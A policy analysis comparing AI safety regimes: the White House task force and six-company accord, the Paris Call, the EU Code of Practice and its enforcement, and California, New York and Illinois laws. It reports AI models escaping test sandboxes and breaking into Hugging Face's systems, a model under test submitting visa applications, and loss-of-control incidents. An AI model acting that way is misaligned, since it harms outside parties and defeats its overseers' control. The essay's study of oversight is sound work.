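The task force first acted in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. It told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders warned that late notification, inadequate corrective action and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They addressed the warning to all AI companies,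 including those that had not signed the accord, but named no penalty.

On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

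One of the vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If it works, it may matter more than the rest of the task force's programme, because officials would learn about incidents that companies now disclose when and how they like. But unless a law requires companies to report incidents, they could still keep them quiet.

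The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds the cybersecurity and biosecurity plans. SpaceX now appears among the six in place of xAI.

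| What each company should do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls, and plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |
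| Put the safeguards fully into practice | No date |
| Complete an audit | No date |

The steps come in a slightly odd order. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, so they will probably review compliance without a finished audit. The task force's 120 days run out around 12 February, less than two weeks after the standards are due.

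The "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor how models behave are also undefined, as Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for officials, but it puts the companies' own organisation between the government and each company.

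Reports disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding", but other reports describe them as voluntary, and the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet its commitments. LaCasse also reports that it is unknown whether a company that misses a deadline will face repercussions.

The December meeting "adds heft" to the accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It does seem to add some weight, because from 1 January a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But the Seoul text also had a deadline, and several companies missed it without penalty.

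### Government power behind a voluntary text

Companies may have reasons outside the accord to cooperate. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies may decline, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

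But the government already had other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the US now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

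After that, a developer that receives a voluntary request from the White House has to consider what else the government could do to it. The developer may hand over a model early, or hire an auditor by 31 December, to stay on good terms with officials who could stop it from selling its best product. Central banks put similar pressure on currency dealers.

The pressure on currency dealers was more specific, though, because central bankers named the practice they objected to. Export controls have no comparable link to the accord. A company that never hires an auditor may suffer no consequences, while one that completes all four layers could still lose permission to offer a model. Unlike a bank, which knows in advance what restrictions it will face if it runs short of capital, an AI developer has to guess. It therefore has more reason to please current officials than to follow the accord.

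An administration can use this kind of power quickly, which is an advantage when a model may be dangerous. But it can also use the power for purposes unrelated to safety, and the next administration may not want to use it at all.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. At Seoul they had signed separate documents. The opening of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork.

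Two sources give different lists of the signatories, and neither explains the difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, for nine countries, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

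The US and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Only two of the six companies in the White House accord, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Call. Microsoft and Mistral also signed it but are not part of the accord.

The text gives companies and governments some separate tasks. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and when only their own staff use it. They will also support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This is similar to Seoul's "as appropriate" and weaker than the accord's promise of an auditor. Mistral still had no published safety framework in June 2026, so the promise to disclose known risks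 could make a noticeable difference there if the company keeps it.

Governments promise less about their own conduct. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but this wording does not oblige them to pass any. Their firmest separate commitment is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. People could use these channels to disclose what a company has left out of its reports.

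The signatories also jointly promise to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. They will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with incident reports, and what it might cover.

One joint commitment resembles the Basel arrangement because, on paper, it puts a national authority between an international text and the company. The signatories commit to ensuring strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. But a Basel standard gives the authority a minimum to impose, while the Paris Call leaves each country to decide what its standards are, or whether to have any. The text also does not specify which country's authority is meant when a company has its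 headquarters in one country and sells its models in another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the United States has not signed. The EU, at least, has a regulator with powers over these companies.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA made the broader argument before the Call, in the essay *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. It expected companies to neglect, evade or ignore voluntary principles, and said it would prefer an international agency that verifies whether they respect common red lines, as inspectors do in the nuclear industry. The Call sets no red lines and provides for no inspectors. Its supporters could reply that countries need comparable test results before they can agree on limits, and that the promised common format would help make results comparable.

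In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse describes their legal status as unclear.

### Do dates and auditors repair the gaps left at Seoul?

The two newer texts improve on Seoul in some respects but drop its most demanding promise, to stop if a model is too dangerous:

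| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies | Six companies and the US president | Governments and companies |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets its own, and promises to stop if it cannot stay within them | None | None in common |
| Outside checks | Optional | An auditor that the company hires | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
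| Dates | One, for publishing a framework | Five steps due by the end of January 2027 | None |
| Follow-up | Nobody | A US government task force | No body named |

Supporters of the accord see the audits as a serious attempt at self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump's remark about complexity also has some merit, since the companies understand their models better than any government agency does, and an auditor who works inside a company can learn things that a visiting official might miss.

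The outside reviews cannot show how thoroughly a company tests its models, which is their largest gap. An auditor with access to the test records could find out within days.

Whether the accord's auditors will have that access depends on the contracts the companies sign with them. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, which gives those auditors some incentive to be lenient. But financial auditors must be legally qualified, common standards define what the accounts should contain, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord's four layers provide for none of this. Under them, the AI auditors' reports go to a board committee, and the company is not required to publish them.

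Critics think audits of this kind miss the main problem. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord's text offers little answer to his objection about the race. An auditor may report that a company's controls have failed, but the accord does not require the company to delay a release while it repairs them, and a rival may be about to launch a similar model.

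If the auditors get proper access, the accord does quite a lot to address one of Seoul's weaknesses, which was that no outsider could see inside the companies. It does less about accountability. The task force can demand an explanation, which nobody could do on behalf of the Seoul summit, but a company that gives a poor one faces no defined consequence. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call contains a common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

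A law could supply what is missing, and the accord's signers have little ground to object to one on principle, given its sentence about codification. But Trump still opposes new federal legislation. In September the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive" and said that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January, and Bill Gates has already asked it for a standalone AI regulator. OpenAI also faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating a computer-fraud law, which applies to the company regardless of any commitments it has signed.

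## The EU Code of Practice: companies sign, a regulator enforces

The EU already has the kind of law that the White House accord mentions only as a possibility. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, including those based elsewhere. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies sign the Code in their own names, as they signed the Seoul commitments, but the European Commission's AI Office can enforce the Act.

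### The duty and the voluntary route

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain technical information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks.

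The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the extra duties for such models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated the threshold.

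The law requires these companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that what this means in practice is unclear. The Code supplies the detail in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models.

The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, much as the British regulator recognises the FX Global Code, but it can still find that a signatory has broken the law. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET therefore overstates the reward for signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity",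 meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act.

### What became of the Seoul promises

Yoshua Bengio, who had called for regulation at the time of the Seoul summit, went on to chair one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter. The chapter keeps the main ideas of the Seoul text and makes most of them more exact:

| | Seoul commitments | Safety and security chapter |
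|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Each company publishes one by the Paris summit | A "state-of-the-art" framework, which the AI Office sees unredacted and the company reassesses at least every 12 months |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own and explains them | Each company sets "systemic risk tiers", justifies them, lists the safeguards each tier needs and estimates when its models will reach the next one |
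| Stopping | "In the extreme", no development or deployment | If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again |
| Changing the framework | Approaches "may evolve" if the company explains why | A dated "changelog, describing how and why", with the new version going to the AI Office |
| Outside influence on decisions | The company explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part | The company describes "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence its decisions |

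The Code also ties its deadlines to each model, whereas the Seoul text set a single date. For example, a developer might notify the Commission on 1 March that it has a model with systemic risk, which it plans to release on 1 May. It must confirm its framework within four weeks of the notification, by 29 March, and at least two weeks before the release. It must get the full text to the AI Office within five business days of the confirmation, and then complete a full risk assessment before the release.

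The promise to stop has changed the most. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the rule, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable. The rule covers ordinary decisions as well as extreme cases, and it applies even to models that only the company's own staff use. Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop in February 2026, but as a signatory it is still committed to this rule, although it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

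The Code also limits a company's ability to change its framework quietly after something goes wrong. A serious incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable gives the company grounds to reassess the framework. The company must record any cases in which it did not follow the framework, and why.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha in Germany. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, so the list has shrunk. Many of the small firms probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter would not apply to them.

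Eight of the 20 Seoul signers have signed the full Code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, the company said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

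Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is going in the wrong direction on AI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also had not signed by January 2026, according to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four companies must still obey the AI Act if they supply general-purpose models in the EU.

By June 2026, Mistral still had not published a safety framework. But if it has a model with systemic risk, the Code requires it to give the AI Office a framework, so the Office may have one that the public has never seen.

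### One investigation, two companies

Suppose the AI Office suspects that two companies have released models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. Only one of them has signed the Code.

The Office would probably start by asking both companies for information. The signatory can refer to the framework and model report it should already have given the Office. The other company has to explain its own method and show that it works. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Office may therefore use the Code to assess even a company that rejects it.

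If the answers do not settle the matter, the Office can evaluate both models itself, and signing the code does not exempt a company. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 cover access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. After an evaluation, the Commission can require either company to reduce the risk.

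It can also propose a fine. The maximum, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million. One with a turnover of 100 million could pay up to 15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. The EU's ceiling for banks is 10 percent of turnover.

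To fine a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. Withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model can each lead to a fine, even if the model turns out to be safe. The company has a right to see the preliminary findings and respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Breaking the Code is not itself grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act. When setting the fine, it must still consider the company's commitments under the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the law specifies no discount, and a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have a weak case for one.

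### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The EU has also amended the Act. Sorainen reports that the amendment postpones certain rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

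Those powers began on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This is awkward for a system that depends on companies telling the regulator about serious incidents.

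The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

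OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

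*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The cases may depend on an exemption for research. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. Bloomberg's sources reply that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission's own guidance, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives some support for a broad reading, because it denies models with systemic risk an exemption for purely internal use. But that passage concerns models a company builds into its own working systems, not models in a test environment.

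The Code clearly covers the period before a model's release, since signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout the model's life. If the lawyers are right about the Act, that part of the Code would be an unenforceable promise, as the whole Seoul text is.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. This would help with complicated cases, but a company fined after five years would probably have replaced the model long before.

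### Did the companies write their own rules?

Companies had a clear opportunity to influence the Code. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that the experts based the first draft partly on contributions from model providers, "as the addressees" of the text, and then discussed it with around 1,000 stakeholders. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the third of the four drafts concentrated on streamlining and simplifying. Companies could also refuse to sign. A code that every leading developer rejected would have been of little use to the Commission, so the drafters had a reason to keep it acceptable to them.

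The main reply is that thirteen independent experts, not the companies, wrote the Code, and civil society groups also commented on the drafts. The EU had passed the Act before the drafting began, so companies could negotiate how to show compliance but not whether the duties existed. This made a threat to refuse much weaker than it would have been at Seoul, where a company that did not sign took on no obligations.

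A simpler draft may reflect lobbying or just good editing, and the drafts alone are not enough to tell which. Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's complaints suggest that companies did not get everything they wanted. Signatories can still influence how the Office applies the Code through their taskforce, which the Office chairs.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

The second, more serious criticism is that a company writes the framework it has to follow, including the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. METR has published a template for companies to use under the Code, with sample wording for these limits. METR says companies may change the wording, which "is not prescribed by the Code of Practice". Two companies could follow the Code carefully and still set quite different limits for biological weapons risk.

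According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must define their tiers in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities, and publish summaries of their frameworks. This makes it harder for a company to loosen its tiers when a profitable model is ready for release, though the company can still set lenient tiers at the start.

The requirement that a framework be "state-of-the-art" could constrain companies more, since the Code defines this as going "beyond best practice" (METR 2025). The Office receives the signatories' full frameworks, so it could compare them and ask a company with an unusually high threshold to justify it. It could also require more safeguards under the Act, whatever the framework allows. The company first proposes how safe its models should be, but a regulator can reject the proposal, unlike under the Seoul commitments.

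The Basel Committee ended up restricting banks' use of their own risk models and setting a floor under the results, which gives some reason for caution about the Code. The Code has no such floor, and regulators would find it hard to set one while nobody can measure an AI model's danger as reliably as a bank's capital.

For now, much depends on whether the Office can check what companies tell it. According to Uuk, organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. In 2025, the experts behind the safety chapter had recommended that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people, with higher pay for technical staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was expanding when its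 powers took effect, but a study by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

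## US state laws that make developers' own safety frameworks enforceable

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most advanced models. Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek a penalty from a company that violates its own framework, but none sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

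### The company writes the standard

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and models that only the company's own staff use. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

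Capital rules set a number that banks must meet, whereas California's SB 53 holds each AI company to the commitments in its own framework. A company that commits to four weeks of tests before each release must by law test for four weeks, while a rival that commits only to "appropriate" tests has a much weaker obligation under the same section.

The legislature built on the voluntary pledges. In its findings, it credited the major developers with making frameworks "an industry best practice", but considered some companies' reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. This kind of conversion from pledge to law is easy to identify because a numbered section of the state's business code binds the company and the Attorney General can enforce it.

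SB 53 covers much of what the Seoul signers promised to put in their frameworks, but not the promise to stop. A company must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't have to name any condition under which it would hold the model back. If its framework does contain such a condition, as most published frameworks do, California can enforce that condition.

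*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind these laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and give public bodies ways to verify their claims. Lawmakers can use that evidence to write better rules later. This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows the right limits, provided the state checks the companies' claims.

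### Three similar laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) follow the California model closely:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | "Frontier models", on the California pattern |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
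| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Same | Publish it and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
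| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states now require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* gives the New York law's thresholds and deadlines.

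The New York supervisor is part of the state's financial regulator. The final law creates an office that reports to the superintendent of financial services and may adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The Attorney General, not this office, takes companies to court. AI developers will therefore send their incident reports to the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office's main tasks are much lighter than bank supervision. It receives these reports and confidential summaries of companies' risk assessments, and it publishes yearly reports. Its power to make rules may prove the most important, because it could set requirements on some matters that the law leaves to the companies.

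Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its framework requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The delay will matter little to a company that already has to publish a framework in California. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists the Illinois incident deadlines in its summary of the act.

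All three laws apply to companies that never signed the Seoul commitments. In Crowell & Moring's view, they cover a developer anywhere in the world if people in one of the states can use its models. But the laws' computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions.

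### A broken promise before and after SB 53

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue promises that outside biologists will test each new model for four weeks before release. When a rival is about to launch, the developer releases its next model after one week of testing.

If the company has only signed the Seoul commitments, it has broken its promise to follow its own framework, but nobody has the authority to act on that. The company could say afterwards that its approach had evolved, or it could say nothing, since the Seoul text does not require it to publish how long each test lasted.

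Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a company for up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. The company must also publish a report, no later than a model's release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Falsely claiming in the report that the tests followed the framework is a second violation, with a further penalty of up to $1 million. The company may not retaliate against an employee who works on such risks for reporting what happened to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

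The company takes in 2 million dollars in less than two hours. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be 300 million dollars. SB 53's penalty alone would hardly deter a company of this size, although a lawsuit would also bring a public judgment and demands for documents.

The company could have avoided the first violation by changing its framework before the release, which the law does not forbid. It has 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. On a literal reading, it could replace the four weeks in its framework with one on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. It would have to show that it had made the change before the release, and its report on the model might reveal the change before 31 March.

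### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul signers, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released programming model and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level, to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that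 the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on substitutes.

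OpenAI may be right about what its staff meant, but it would have been in a better position if it had clarified the framework before a model reached the threshold. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty without removing the violation. A court could also decide what the framework means, which nobody can do for the Seoul text. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

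### The Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. SB 53 had been of limited use in this case. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

The law defines four kinds of critical incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this is debatable because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the incident would count only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

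Amendments narrowed the California bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards the narrower coverage as a mistake. In September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois, which also have binding laws, asked the leading companies to agree on a voluntary industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

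California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Bonta, OpenAI told investigators that it knew of 80 incidents involving loss of control and access to outsiders' networks and websites, but did not give them the details they asked for.

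In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and of being a public nuisance, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Neither ground requires a breach of SB 53. The state objects to weak safety procedures and to "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major AI laboratory had found.

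A nonprofit called LASST had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on a state statute that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

### When a safety promise counts as deception

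Consumer law offers a second way to enforce a company's promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices nationwide. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product.

The company that promised four weeks of testing could fail this test if it left the promise on its website after deciding not to keep it. A reasonable reader would take "four weeks" literally. Materiality is harder to establish. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has probably never opened the developer's safety framework, while a hospital choosing a supplier might have read it closely. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the company could reply that it wrote the framework for governments and researchers.

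A sincere promise about the future is a weaker basis for a legal case than a false statement of fact. A company that intended to run four weeks of tests did not mislead anyone when it published the promise. If it doesn't run the tests but later claims that it did, the case against it is much simpler.

The FTC's first case against a company often ends in an order without a fine, and penalties follow if the company breaks the order. In 2014 Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users about whether their messages disappeared. It paid no fine but had to accept outside monitoring of its privacy practices for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer could give an outsider regular access to its safety work, which the Seoul text does not require.

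CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not accused either company of deception in these requests for evidence.

States have similar laws. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes them as flexible and reports that Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general had earlier asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Florida sued the company in June 2026, partly under its law against deceptive practices. According to TokenFeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* (2026), an anonymous and rather sarcastic summary, the state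 alleges, among other things, that OpenAI spent only 1 to 2 percent of its computing power on safety after promising 20 percent. Anyone with the company's records could check a promise like that, although Florida and OpenAI may disagree about which computing power it covered.

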